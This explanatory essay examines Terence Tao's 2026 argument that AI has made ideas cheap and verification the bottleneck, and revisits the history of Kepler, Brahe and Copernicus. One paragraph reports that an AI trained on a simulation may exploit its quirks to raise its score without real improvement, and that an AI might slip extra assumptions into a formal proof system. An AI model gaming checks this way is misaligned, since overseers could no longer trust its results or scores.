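# Terence Tao's claim that AI makes ideas cheap and verification the bottleneck in mathematics

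## What Tao said in March 2026, and what he meant by verification

Terence Tao is an Australian-American mathematician and a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In 2006 he won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The University of St Andrews' *Terence Chi-Shen Tao* lists the fields of his prize-winning work as partial differential equations, combinatorics, harmonic analysis and additive number theory. He now uses artificial intelligence (AI) tools in his own research, tracks AI solutions to the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and writes about both on his blog and on the social network Mastodon.

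Mathematicians pose questions, guess at answers (conjectures), and look for strategies to prove them. A proof is an argument in which every step follows from agreed starting points or earlier results. Other people then check the proof and decide what it is worth. Until recently, proofs were the scarce part of this work. AI systems can now produce large numbers of conjectures, strategies and whole proofs, many of them wrong. In March 2026, Tao argued that the difficulty had moved from having ideas to sorting them.

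### The interview

The best-known version of the claim comes from a podcast interview released on 20 March 2026, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Terence Tao – Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*. The two had been talking about Johannes Kepler, who found the laws of planetary motion by trying one relationship after another against a store of observations. Patel imagined millions of AI systems hunting for such regularities in every field, and supposed that Tao did not see a shortage of them as the bottleneck in science. (A bottleneck is the slowest stage of a process, which limits the output however fast the other stages run.)

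Tao agreed. He said AI had driven the cost of generating ideas almost to zero, much as the internet had done with the cost of communication. He called this amazing, "but it doesn't create abundance by itself". People can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem, and somebody has to verify and evaluate them. The existing filters date from a time when there were fewer theories to check. Scientists built peer review, in which experts judge a paper before a journal publishes it, partly to hold back amateurs with their own theories of the universe. Researchers can debate any one paper and agree on it within a few years, but Tao said this stops working at a thousand papers a day.

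The passage is about science in general. The examples around it are the bit, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), Copernicus and Darwin, and AI's record on mathematical problems comes up only later in the interview. The Decoder's article *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* quotes the passage accurately, but at the end of a piece that is mostly about mathematical practice. The article opens with Tao's comparison of AI to the automobile, which he had posted in a five-post Mastodon thread on 18 March, two days before the interview came out. Readers could easily mistake the comparison and the passage for a single argument about proofs.

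Earlier in the interview, Tao had doubted that hypotheses were still the bottleneck. His reason was that much of science now starts from huge datasets and uses statistics to draw hypotheses from them. The shortage of hypotheses had therefore begun to ease before language models arrived.

Still, reading the claim as one about mathematics does Tao no injustice, because he had been making it about mathematics for weeks. On 23 February Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that people naively take the number of new ideas to set the pace of progress in the field. He proposed a different quantity:

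(number of good new ideas) × (signal-to-noise ratio of the idea pool)

On this view, a bad idea can do harm by wasting more time than it saves. Tao called the formula a massive oversimplification because it sorts all ideas into good and bad. But unlike a plain count of ideas, it allows for the possibility that many new ideas, some of them good, could slow a field down.

### The event at UCLA

On 4 March, OpenAI held a public conversation between Tao and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics. OpenAI's transcript, *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), lists several of Tao's answers under the moderator's name, but his argument is clear enough to follow.

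Tao divided mathematical work into six tasks: generating problems, generating strategies, choosing a strategy, carrying it out, verifying it and communicating the result. Mathematicians have always had to be reasonably good at all six. AI and computer checking might let people specialise, as other industries did long ago, but the tasks have to speed up together. If a team automates strategy generation without speeding up verification, it ends up with hundreds of possible strategies that it cannot use.

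Tao was thinking of First Proof, a challenge held that February. Several mathematicians posted ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published, and people tried to solve them with AI tools. The tools produced many proofs, some terrible and some quite good, and Tao saw "a definite verification bottleneck". His rule of thumb, drawn from this kind of experience, is that the amount of AI people can productively use before the output becomes slop (worthless material in bulk) is roughly proportional to how strict their verification is.

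### Correct, new, important

"Verification" covers several things in these remarks. Tao said First Proof lacked an effective way to evaluate how novel and interesting each proof was, which is separate from whether it was correct. Any mathematical result raises at least three questions: is it correct, is it new, and does it matter? It helps to call the first *verification* and the other two *evaluation*.

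A proof can settle whether a result is correct because correctness depends only on the argument. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even one. If the numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2(a + b + 1), an even number. Anyone who knows the definitions can check those steps without knowing who wrote them or why, and so can a computer, if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. But you can't tell from the proof whether the result is new (this one is in Euclid's *Elements*) or important.

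A proof can be correct without being new. At UCLA, Tao described a pattern from the Erdős problems. Someone announces that AI has solved an open problem, and a day or so later someone else, often using an AI search tool, finds nearly the same argument in the literature. AI therefore also helps by making such duplicates easier to find.

Importance is much harder to judge. Tao told Patel that it depends on the future and on what other people happen to adopt. Decimal numerals, for example, are useful largely because everyone uses them. Computers might have run on three-valued digits, and neural networks trained on data were a niche interest for a long time before they proved useful. He concluded that nobody can objectively grade a scientific achievement in isolation, and that AI may never be able to learn this kind of judgment by reinforcement, which trains a system by scoring its outputs. Tao's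 slides *Math 2.0* (2026), from a talk in October, make the same distinction within mathematics, where people disagree about which work is interesting or fruitful but broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof.

Mathematicians have long been able to show that their work is novel and interesting by solving a known open problem, which Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes as the easiest way to verify both. If experts have tried to solve a problem and failed, a solution is probably new and they probably care about the answer, so what remains is to check that the solution is correct.

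It is less clear how well this holds up when the solver is a machine. At UCLA, Tao imagined a future AI that runs for an hour and produces a proof, when people had really wanted the failed attempts, the examples and the links to other work from the problem. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest essay on Tao's blog, Henry Cohn (2026) wrote that academic mathematics is about understanding, and that answers are useful but aren't the goal. Later in 2026, Tao came to treat understanding as a separate stage after verification.

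### Checking a proof and checking a theory

Mathematics is unusual in that it can settle some questions so firmly. A proof needs no experiment or data from the world, as Tao notes in the October slides. In principle, a person with a pencil and the standard textbooks can check it from start to finish. A theory about the climate or a disease has to be tested against observations, which cost money and take time, and a theory that fits all the observations so far may not fit later ones.

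Scientists sometimes use a computer simulation in place of the real world, and at the UCLA event Tao explained why this works only up to a point. If engineers train an AI to reproduce the output of a weather simulation, it may eventually exploit some feature of the simulation that real weather does not share, and its score will keep rising while its forecasts get no better. A check that works well for people, who mostly do not try to defeat it, may fail when a system is trained to maximise its score on it. Formal proof is not completely immune, since an AI might slip an extra assumption into the formal system, but Tao thought mathematics had the best chance of reaching high levels of automation. A failed proof strategy also wastes only some time, whereas a failed bridge or operation does far more harm.

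Tao qualified this optimism by saying that the high bar applies to proving things people have already specified they want to prove. Plenty of mathematics has a different aim, such as finding a good definition, a promising conjecture or a theory that explains many facts at once. An AI might offer a hundred strategies for a problem, but only a human expert could give an informed opinion of them.

Tao gave Patel an example from the history of prime numbers. Carl Friedrich Gauss computed a long table of primes and noticed that the number of primes up to x is roughly x divided by the natural logarithm of x, but he could not prove it. The conjecture was an excellent idea supported by data, and for a long time it was more like a physical law than a theorem. Mathematicians today are similarly convinced by a statistical picture of the primes that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, which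 is the twin prime conjecture, but they have no proof. Tao would like a semi-formal way to measure how plausible such a claim is, but called this more of a wish than a plan.

The "ideas" in Tao's interview with Patel include candidate proofs, which have a decisive test, and theories, conjectures and strategies, which mostly do not. Tao talked more about the second group.

### What a bottleneck does to output

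An example with invented numbers shows why making ideas easier to generate might add so little. Suppose that 20 proofs arrive each week and the available experts can check 5, so the backlog grows by 15 a week. If AI raises arrivals to 200 a week, the experts still check only 5, and the backlog grows by 195 a week. Doubling the number of experts, by contrast, would double the number of checked proofs.

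Producing more proofs can make things worse if quality falls as volume rises. Suppose one in ten of the original 20 proofs is correct, and the experts pick which ones to check at random. They confirm one correct proof every two weeks. If only one in fifty of the 200 is correct, there are four correct proofs a week instead of two, but the experts now find one only every ten weeks. Tao's signal-to-noise factor represents this effect. A filter that takes little effort to run could help without adding experts, by removing most of the bad proofs before anyone reads them.

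The second calculation concerns a single project. If generating ideas takes 60% of the time and AI makes that part free, the other 40% remains, and the project runs 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. No improvement in idea generation can beat that figure. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. When a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 0.6, a tenfold gain in generation already makes the project about 2.2 times as fast, so going from tenfold to free adds very little. The formula also assumes that the remaining work stays the same size. If free ideas mean more candidates to check, the 40% grows and the gain shrinks.

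### Tao's own papers

Patel asked Tao in which year AI would make him twice as productive. Tao replied that productivity is not quite one-dimensional. He said the papers he writes now would take about five times longer without AI, but AI would not save much time if he wrote one of his 2020 papers again, to the same standard and with no extras.

Tao's papers now contain more code, more pictures, more numerical work and deeper searches of the literature. A plot that once took hours now takes minutes, but before AI he would have described it in words instead. He says AI has made the papers "richer and broader", but not necessarily deeper. He still works out the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper.

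Amdahl's law explains both answers. If AI makes a present-day paper five times faster to produce, it must be speeding up at least four-fifths of the work that the paper would take by hand. That share was small in a 2020 paper, so the gain is small too. Quoting the factor of five as Tao's speed-up therefore relies on the more favourable of the two comparisons.

*Terence Tao: AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Chris Nicholson, 2026), which OpenAI posted after the UCLA conference, has a warmer tone. It reports Tao's verdict that AI in these fields now "saves more time than it wastes". In September 2024 Tao had compared an earlier OpenAI model to a mediocre graduate student. By March 2026 he could try "crazier things", because a first test took little effort and quickly showed whether an idea failed at once. OpenAI sells these tools, but the article also reports that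 Tao found them useful as assistants and less helpful as sources of deep original ideas.

Two weeks later Tao reached the opposite conclusion about a different task. He told Patel that when the standard techniques leave a hole in an argument, AI can suggest things to try, but chasing these suggestions often "wastes more time than it saves". Both remarks fit the claim that AI makes ideas cheap. If a suggestion takes no time to produce and an hour to test, and one in fifty works, each success takes fifty hours on average. AI had made candidate ideas almost effortless to produce, but in March 2026 it still took a lot of work to find a good idea for the hardest step of a proof. The tools were improving quickly, though. By October Tao was telling audiences that people with no special expertise could increasingly get AI to solve open problems once thought difficult.

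## Kepler's laws: many wrong ideas tested against Brahe's data

Patel opened his interview with Tao by asking how Kepler, a German astronomer (1571–1630), discovered the three laws of planetary motion. Tao said that Kepler had many ideas, most of them wrong, and could tell which were right because he had the observations of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who had spent decades measuring the sky. This outline is right, but Tao got some of the details wrong, and a few of those errors affect what we can learn about AI from the story.

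### Five solids for six planets

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the planets circle the Sun. His system fixed the relative sizes of their orbits. The inner planets sit close together, while wide gaps separate Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Thinking 3D's *Johannes Kepler's Mysterium Cosmographicum* points out that this uneven spacing puzzled anyone who believed in a well-ordered universe.

Kepler, then a young mathematics teacher in Graz, wanted to know why there were six planets and why their orbits were spaced as they were. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) quotes his own account of the search. He lost most of the summer of 1595 to false starts. On 19 July he was drawing triangles inside a circle for his class when he saw that they outlined a smaller circle, and that the ratio between the two circles was almost the same as that between the orbits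 of Saturn and Jupiter. He looked for similar figures for the other planets, found none that worked, and then tried three dimensions. There are exactly five regular solids (the cube, tetrahedron, octahedron, dodecahedron and icosahedron), one for each gap between the six planets.

Each solid fixes the ratio between the radii of two spheres, the largest one that fits inside it and the one that passes through its corners. For a cube with sides of length 2, the radii are 1 and √3, about 1.73. Kepler put the cube between Jupiter and Saturn, so the outer sphere belonged to Saturn and the inner one to Jupiter. Because a planet's distance from the Sun varies, he gave each sphere some thickness and compared the inner planet's farthest distance with the outer planet's nearest. The table gives the first as a fraction of the second.

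| Gap | Solid | Kepler's prediction | From Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn–Jupiter | Cube | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Jupiter–Mars | Tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Mars–Earth | Dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.757 |
| Earth–Venus | Icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Venus–Mercury | Octahedron | 0.707 | 0.723 |

For the last row, the sphere inside an octahedron gives 0.577, which is far off, so Kepler used a larger sphere that fits the square formed by the octahedron's edges. He published the scheme in 1596 as *Mysterium cosmographicum* ("The Secret of the Universe"). Brahe received a copy and thought it a clever and polished speculation.

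Tao told Patel that Kepler enclosed Earth's orbit in a cube and that the sphere around the cube almost perfectly matched the orbit of Mars. Kepler actually put a dodecahedron between the two orbits, though this slip doesn't affect Tao's argument. With a cube, Mars's smallest distance from the Sun would be 1.73 times Earth's greatest distance, while the Copernican figure is 1.32.

Tao's account of how the theory failed matters more. He said that once Kepler had Brahe's data, he was disappointed to find that the theory was off "by 10% or something". That is about right for the worst gap, between Saturn and Jupiter, and the others fit to about 5%. But the misfit was already there in 1596, before Kepler had any of Brahe's data, and he dismissed it with the remark that "no one will wonder, considering such a great distance". ThatsMaths' *Kepler's Magnificent Mysterium Cosmographicum* (2016) uses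 modern average distances and gives a Saturn–Jupiter ratio of 1.837, against 1.732 for the cube, a difference of about 6%.

Brahe's data did not make Kepler give up the solids either. In *Harmonies of the World* (1619, English translation 1939), he checked them one by one against the new, accurate distances. The tetrahedron fitted, but the other four solids left a gap or an overlap. So he concluded that God had combined the solids with other principles, which he found in musical harmony. A few years later he reissued the 1596 book with new footnotes but left its text unchanged.

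### How Kepler got the data

Kepler first visited Brahe near Prague in February 1600. Brahe guarded his observations, though at meals he let slip a figure for one planet one day and for another the next. But he assigned Kepler the orbit of Mars, which was lucky because that orbit is noticeably off-centre. The two worked together for less than ten months. Brahe died on 24 October 1601, and within two days Kepler had succeeded him as imperial mathematician.

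Tao says that Kepler "just stole the data". "Stole" is too strong, though Brahe's heirs would probably have agreed with it. *Publish or Perish* (Voelkel, 1999) describes a legal dispute in which both sides had a case. Kepler ended up in charge of Brahe's unpublished work rather by accident. The emperor had promised the heirs 20,000 talers for the observations but paid only a few thousand, so they still considered the data family property. Kepler admitted in a letter of 1605 that he had acted quickly while the heirs were off their guard.

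Tao is right that Kepler and Brahe's heirs fought over the observations. The heirs won the right to censor what Kepler published from them. Kepler finished his book on Mars, *Astronomia nova* ("The New Astronomy"), in 1605, and it came out in 1609 with a preface by Brahe's son-in-law warning readers about the liberties Kepler had taken.

### Eight arcminutes

Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of notes for a philosophy course, traces Kepler's work on Mars and includes the numbers. Astronomers measure positions in the sky as angles. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

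Kepler began with a fairly traditional model in which Mars moves on a circle, with the Sun a little to one side of the centre. On the other side is a point called the equant, from which Mars would appear to move at a constant angular speed. Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer whose system had dominated for 1,400 years, put the centre exactly halfway between the Sun and the equant. Kepler let it fall anywhere on the line between them.

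That left four unknown quantities, so he needed four observations. He had twelve, taken when Earth lay directly between the Sun and Mars, so that Mars was in the same direction from both. No formula existed for solving the problem, and he went through some seventy rounds of trial and error until the model fitted four of the twelve. He then checked it against the other eight. The average error was about 50 arcseconds (less than one arcminute) and the worst was just over 2 arcminutes, which made the model about as accurate as the observations.

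By the usual standard he had finished. But the model also implied how far Mars was from the Sun, and Kepler could check that separately. The distances he found by triangulation put the centre of the circle near the halfway point, while his model put it a little over 0.6 of the way. When he moved the centre to the middle, the distances improved, but the directions were now wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. No placement of the centre satisfied both tests. Kepler's theory had predicted the direction of Mars almost perfectly, and he discovered it was false only because he required one model to get both the directions and the distances right.

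An error of 8 arcminutes is about a quarter of the width of the Moon. In a passage quoted on the website Kepler's Discovery, Kepler noted that Ptolemy had not claimed to observe more finely than 10 arcminutes. Brahe's observations were accurate to about 2 arcminutes, so Kepler couldn't blame the error on bad observations and keep the circle, as he could have with older data. He wrote that these eight minutes alone had led the way to a reform of all astronomy.

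Tao says Brahe's data were ten times more precise than any earlier data. The figures in the Tufts University notes suggest a factor of about five, but his point still holds, because the decisive error was too small to detect with earlier data but large enough to detect with Brahe's.

### From the circle to the ellipse

Kepler now doubted both the circle and the equant. He replaced the equant first. He believed that a force from the rotating Sun pushed the planets around and weakened with distance, so a planet's speed should be inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. Calculating positions from this rule meant adding up distances all around the orbit. As a shortcut, he used areas instead, with the rule that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

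This is now called Kepler's second law, and he found it before the first. At either end of its orbit, a planet at distance r and speed v sweeps out an area of ½rvt in a short time t, so rv must be the same at both ends. The nearest and farthest distances Kepler found for Mars were 1.382 and 1.665 times Earth's average distance, so Mars should move about 1.2 times as fast (1.665/1.382) at its nearest point as at its farthest.

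He then combined the area rule with a circular orbit. The predictions were good at the ends and sides of the orbit, but in between they were about 8 arcminutes too far ahead in one place and 8 behind in another. Kepler concluded that the orbit had to be narrower than a circle and tried an egg shape, which he approximated with an ellipse to simplify the calculations. Now the errors were about 8 arcminutes in the opposite direction. The circle was too wide by almost the same amount as the egg was too narrow, so the orbit had to lie midway between them. That curve is also an ellipse, only 0.43% narrower than it is long.

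This took Kepler years, with a long interruption to write a book on optics. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, he had written fifty-one chapters by early 1605 and still had not found the ellipse. When he tested the final model on 28 of Brahe's observations, the average error was under 3 arcminutes and the largest under 6. The standard tables of the time had been wrong about Mars by nearly 5 degrees in 1593.

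Even so, other curves very close to an ellipse would have fitted the observations about as well. Kepler had considered one that he called "puffy-cheeked". The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography says that it matched Brahe's data to within their accuracy and that Kepler rejected it because of a mistake in his own calculation, while the Tufts notes put its errors outside the acceptable range. Kepler settled on the ellipse because he could connect it to a physical cause, a magnetic interaction in which the Sun alternately attracts and repels the planet. Isaac Newton later remarked that Kepler had only guessed the ellipse.

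### The third law and Bode's rule

The third law relates different planets to each other. Measure each planet's period T (the time it takes to go round the Sun) in years, and its average distance a in units of Earth's distance. Then

T² = a³

Mars orbits the Sun in 687 days, or 1.881 years, and 1.881² = 3.54. Its average distance from the Sun is 1.524 times Earth's, and 1.524³ = 3.54. Saturn takes 29.46 years at 9.54 times Earth's distance, and both 29.46² and 9.54³ come to 868.

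Kepler had wanted a rule relating the planets' periods to their distances from the Sun since 1596, when he proposed one based on his idea that the solar force weakens with distance. Under that rule, dividing the inner planet's period by the average of the two planets' periods should give the ratio of their distances. For Jupiter and Saturn this gives 0.574, close enough to the Copernican value of 0.572 that he would have thought he had found a law if he had checked only that pair. For Mercury and Venus it gives 0.563, but the Copernican value was 0.500.

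Kepler first thought of the correct relation on 8 March 1618, but he rejected it because of a calculation error. He returned to it on 15 May, found that it worked, and published it the next year in *Harmonies of the World*. Tao suggested to Patel that Kepler may have played down this third law because he sensed that six planets were too few to be sure. But Kepler wrote that the law was "absolutely certain and exact", and that it fitted so well that he at first thought he was dreaming.

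Tao's caution about six data points is right even if Kepler did not share it, and he illustrated it with a second rule. It is usually named after the German astronomer Johann Bode, although Johann Titius had published it earlier. It predicts a planet's distance from its place in line:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Venus has n = 0, Earth 1, Mars 2, Jupiter 4 and Saturn 5. No planet has n = 3. Mercury's distance is just the constant term, 0.4. The next table compares the rule's distances with those calculated from the observed periods using Kepler's third law.

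| Body | Bode's rule | Kepler's third law | Observed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | 9.54 |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Bode knew of six planets, as Kepler had. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, within about 2% of the predicted distance, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, in the empty place between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers were understandably excited. In 1846 they found Neptune, and the rule was out by 29%. (Uranus had already finished off the solids, because seven planets have six gaps and there is no sixth regular solid.)

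Six distances are a weak test of a formula like Bode's, which has three adjustable numbers, a special case for Mercury and a skipped place. With that much freedom, many different formulas will come close. Suppose a wrong formula has a 1% chance of fitting the six planets by luck. Someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that fits (if the chances are independent), and a computer that tries 10,000 will find about 100. So as ideas become easier to generate, a good fit to the same data becomes weaker evidence. This is a stronger reason for Tao's worry than the amount of checking to be done.

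Kepler's law looked better than Bode's even on six planets, because it has only one number to adjust, the power of the distance, and fits to a small fraction of 1%. But the six planets could not show that either rule would hold for a seventh. Further evidence for Kepler's law came when he found that the four known moons of Jupiter followed the same relation, and when Newton connected it to gravity in 1687. A planet moving in a circle accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²a/T². If T² is proportional to a³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/a², so the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. Newton could test the same inverse-square rule on the Moon. Nobody found a comparable explanation for Bode's rule before Neptune refuted it.

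### Was Kepler a "high-temperature LLM"?

Patel proposed that Kepler was "a high-temperature LLM", meaning a large language model set to produce unusual output. (The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya credited the comparison to Tao in its headline, *Terence Tao Compares Kepler's Discovery Process to a High-Temperature LLM*.) On this view, Kepler tried random relationships for twenty years, and one happened to be a law of nature. The third law appears in a book about the music of the planets, in which Earth's notes are mi-fa-mi, for misery and famine. Patel argued that language models could do the same kind of thing if they had data like Brahe's to check against.

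Temperature controls how predictable a language model's output is. The model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one. Before picking, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.75 and 0.25, so the model picks the unlikely word more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the likelier word approaches 1.

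Tao partly agreed. He said Kepler had to go through many ideas and probably never published some that didn't fit. But he added that ideas need an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop", and that people who celebrate Kepler should celebrate Brahe too. Kepler's work on Mars supports this. His ideas could be wrong for years without doing lasting harm because he kept finding the errors by checking them against Brahe's observations. That testing included about four years of calculations with six-digit numbers, all by hand. A computer could now do the arithmetic almost instantly, but it could not have replaced Brahe's decades of observing.

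An anonymous blogger, extrasmall0, in *Kepler Was a High-Temperature LLM*, connected the comparison to a remark Tao made about a year he spent at the Institute for Advanced Study with no teaching duties. Tao ran out of ideas after a few months and concluded that some distraction is useful because it adds "randomness and temperature". New Savanna's *Terrence Tao talks with Dwarkesh Patel about Kepler discovering his 3 laws* (2026) reprinted the exchange and called it "a real case of creativity".

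The word "random" is the weak part of Patel's comparison, because historians describe Kepler's search as much more directed. Stephenson argues in *Kepler's Physical Astronomy* that physical principles now known to be incorrect were important in creating the first two laws. Gingerich (2019) stresses that Kepler's interest in physical causes set him against his teachers, including Michael Maestlin. In 1616 Maestlin was still advising him to leave physical causes out of astronomy and rely on geometry and arithmetic.

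Kepler's physical reasoning guided his search. Earlier astronomers had measured planetary motion from an empty point at the centre of Earth's orbit, but Kepler measured it from the Sun because he thought only a physical body could move a planet. He also expected Earth to speed up and slow down like the other planets, and corrected its orbit accordingly. These two changes reduced the errors for Mars from more than 4 degrees to a few arcminutes before he tried an oval orbit. His belief in a solar force also led him to the area law.

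Kepler's ideas about physics also slowed him down. In July 1603 he wrote to a friend that if only the orbit were a perfect ellipse, he could use mathematics the ancient Greeks had already worked out. He did not adopt the ellipse for well over another year, largely because he saw no physical reason for a planet to follow one. A more random search might have tried the ellipse sooner.

Kepler also learned from the size and direction of each error, which simple random sampling does not do. The circle missed by 8 arcminutes one way and the egg shape by about 8 the other, so he knew to look halfway between. Knowing only that both curves were wrong would have helped him far less. An AI system that can study its failed attempts could do the same, but much of its success would then come from the feedback rather than the temperature.

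*Astronomia nova* reads like a diary of false starts, and much of Kepler's reputation for trying everything comes from it. Voelkel studied the manuscripts and found that Kepler's real path differed from the one in the book. He attributes the book's unusual narrative form partly to the threat of censorship by Brahe's heirs. Counting the failures in the book is therefore a risky way to reconstruct how Kepler searched.

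Patel's description fits the third law best. Kepler was looking for harmonies when he found it, and he had no physical derivation at the time. But Tao goes too far when he says that Kepler had no explanation for any of his laws and that it was "all driven by experiment". Kepler had explanations for all three, and they were wrong. He explained the third about a year after he published it. He argued that a planet's period should grow with the length of its path and the amount of matter in it, and shrink with the strength of the Sun's force and the planet's volume. The path length is proportional to the planet's distance from the Sun, a, and he thought the force fell as 1/a, so these two factors make the period proportional to a². To get the correct power of 3/2, which he already knew, he assumed that the density of the planets falls as 1/√a, with little evidence beyond rough telescopic estimates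 of their sizes.

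## Copernicus and Ptolemy: can a better theory predict worse?

A theory can be on the right track and still predict badly if nobody has finished it. In his interview with Patel, Tao gave the example of Copernicus's Sun-centred system, which Kepler started from. He said it was a lot simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system "but much less accurate", because astronomers had been adjusting Ptolemy's for over a thousand years. Only Kepler's version, which he could test against Brahe's observations of Mars, was more accurate than Ptolemy's. Tao argued that a theory that solves part of a problem can look worse than a wrong theory that people have extended until it answers every question.

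Historians have checked both parts of the example, and neither is quite right. The two systems made errors of about the same size, and by one count Copernicus's was more complicated. Tao's general point still holds, but the history supports it in a different way.

### Two descriptions of the same sky

Both systems had to explain two irregularities. Mars normally drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 780 days it stops, moves backwards for a couple of months and then resumes its eastward drift. Its speed also varies with its position. According to the Tufts University notes, it appears to move 40% faster in Capricorn than in Cancer, on the opposite side of the sky.

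Ptolemy explained the backward motion with two circles. Mars moves around a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of the epicycle moves around a larger circle, the deferent. Mars appears to move backwards, as seen from Earth, when it is on the inner part of the epicycle. To account for the varying speed, Ptolemy put Earth on one side of the deferent's centre and the equant on the other.

Copernicus treated the backward motion as an illusion. Earth takes 365 days to go round the Sun and Mars takes 687, so Earth regularly overtakes Mars, which then seems to slip backwards. The two periods also give the interval between these episodes:

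1/365.25 − 1/687 = 1/780

Copernicus objected to the equant because it broke the ancient rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. Instead, he used an off-centre circle with a small epicycle for planets such as Mars. According to the Tufts notes, his system was mathematically a Sun-centred version of one by Ibn al-Shatir, a fourteenth-century astronomer in Damascus who had reworked Ptolemy's system.

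For the main circles, Copernicus and Ptolemy did the same calculation. Let **M** be the arrow from the Sun to Mars and **E** the arrow from the Sun to Earth. An observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction **M** − **E**. Copernicus drew both arrows from the Sun, while Ptolemy in effect started from Earth and added **M**, as the deferent, to −**E**, as the epicycle, which gives the same direction. Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars was about two-thirds the size of its deferent, which is also roughly the ratio of Earth's orbit to Mars's.

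Moving the Sun to the centre does not by itself make the predictions more accurate. Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* uses this to reject the popular story that Copernicus was trying to fix bad predictions. Copernicus knew that in 1503 Saturn was a degree and a half ahead of its position in the tables and Mars two degrees behind, but he never mentioned inaccuracy as a reason for his theory.

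### How large the errors were

In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), the historian Owen Gingerich used modern calculations of where the planets were in the sixteenth century to compare the accuracy of almanacs by Johannes Stoeffler, who used Ptolemy's theory, and Johannes Stadius, the first to base a major almanac on Copernicus's. Their largest errors were about the same size. The Ptolemaic almanacs were sometimes wrong about Mars by 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon, and the Copernican tables were still off by nearly 5 degrees in 1625.

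Brahe came across one of the worst cases in August 1593. *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) reproduces the figures from Brahe's log book. He observed Mars at a longitude of 346° 7½′. The Copernican tables gave 342° 0′, about 4 degrees too low, and the Ptolemaic tables gave 351° 26′, about 5 degrees too high.

The Copernican error came from Ptolemy's assumption that planets move around their epicycles at a constant speed. When Copernicus turned the epicycle into Earth's orbit, he kept the constant speed, although every other planet in his system sped up and slowed down. This put Earth's orbit slightly in the wrong place. Kepler removed most of the error by correcting the orbit's position while he still used circular orbits.

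Brahe had been comparing the two theories since he was seventeen. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the comparisons from his notebooks, which run from 1564 to 1601. The table shows how often each theory came closer to the longitude he observed.

| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
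| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 4 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 0 |

Copernicus did clearly better on the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For Saturn, the median margin was about 2 degrees when Copernicus was closer and 3 arcminutes when Ptolemy was closer. Ptolemy did better on the Sun and Venus. He was also closer in 84 of 132 comparisons of the same three planets' latitudes (how far a planet is above or below the Sun's yearly path).

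The comparisons are not independent, since Brahe often made several observations within a few days. More than half of the Mars comparisons come from 1591 and 1593. Part of Copernicus's improvement also probably came from newer numerical values, which had little to do with the Sun. Gingerich found that the standard Ptolemaic tables, compiled in the thirteenth century, still used almost the same values as Ptolemy himself.

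Even so, this record gives little support for Tao's phrase "much less accurate." He was repeating a common belief. Inference quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who wrote in 1957 that the Copernican tables were measurably better for most purposes, and a few years later that Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. In 1990 the economist Gregory Mankiw went further, calling Ptolemy's predictions superior in a parable about macroeconomics.

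### Was the new system simpler?

Copernicus used 18 circles to Ptolemy's 15, counting only those needed for longitudes. Many popular histories instead give Ptolemy about 80 circles and Copernicus 34. Copernicus did claim 34 in an early sketch of his theory, but Gingerich calls the contrast fictitious.

Astronomers had not kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system either, so the "increasingly complicated ad hoc fixes" in Tao's account are largely a myth. A 1969 encyclopaedia article claimed that each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. Gingerich recomputed the thirteenth-century tables and found a single epicycle for each outer planet. He then used the tables to generate three centuries of daily planetary positions, which closely matched Stoeffler's.

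Copernicus did simplify the system in a way that this count doesn't measure. In Ptolemy's system, doubling both of a planet's circles leaves its direction unchanged, so astronomers couldn't use the planets' directions to compare the sizes of different planets' circles. In Copernicus's system, Earth's orbit is part of the calculation for every planet, which gives them all a common scale. Copernicus compared the older astronomy to a figure made of well-drawn limbs from different bodies.

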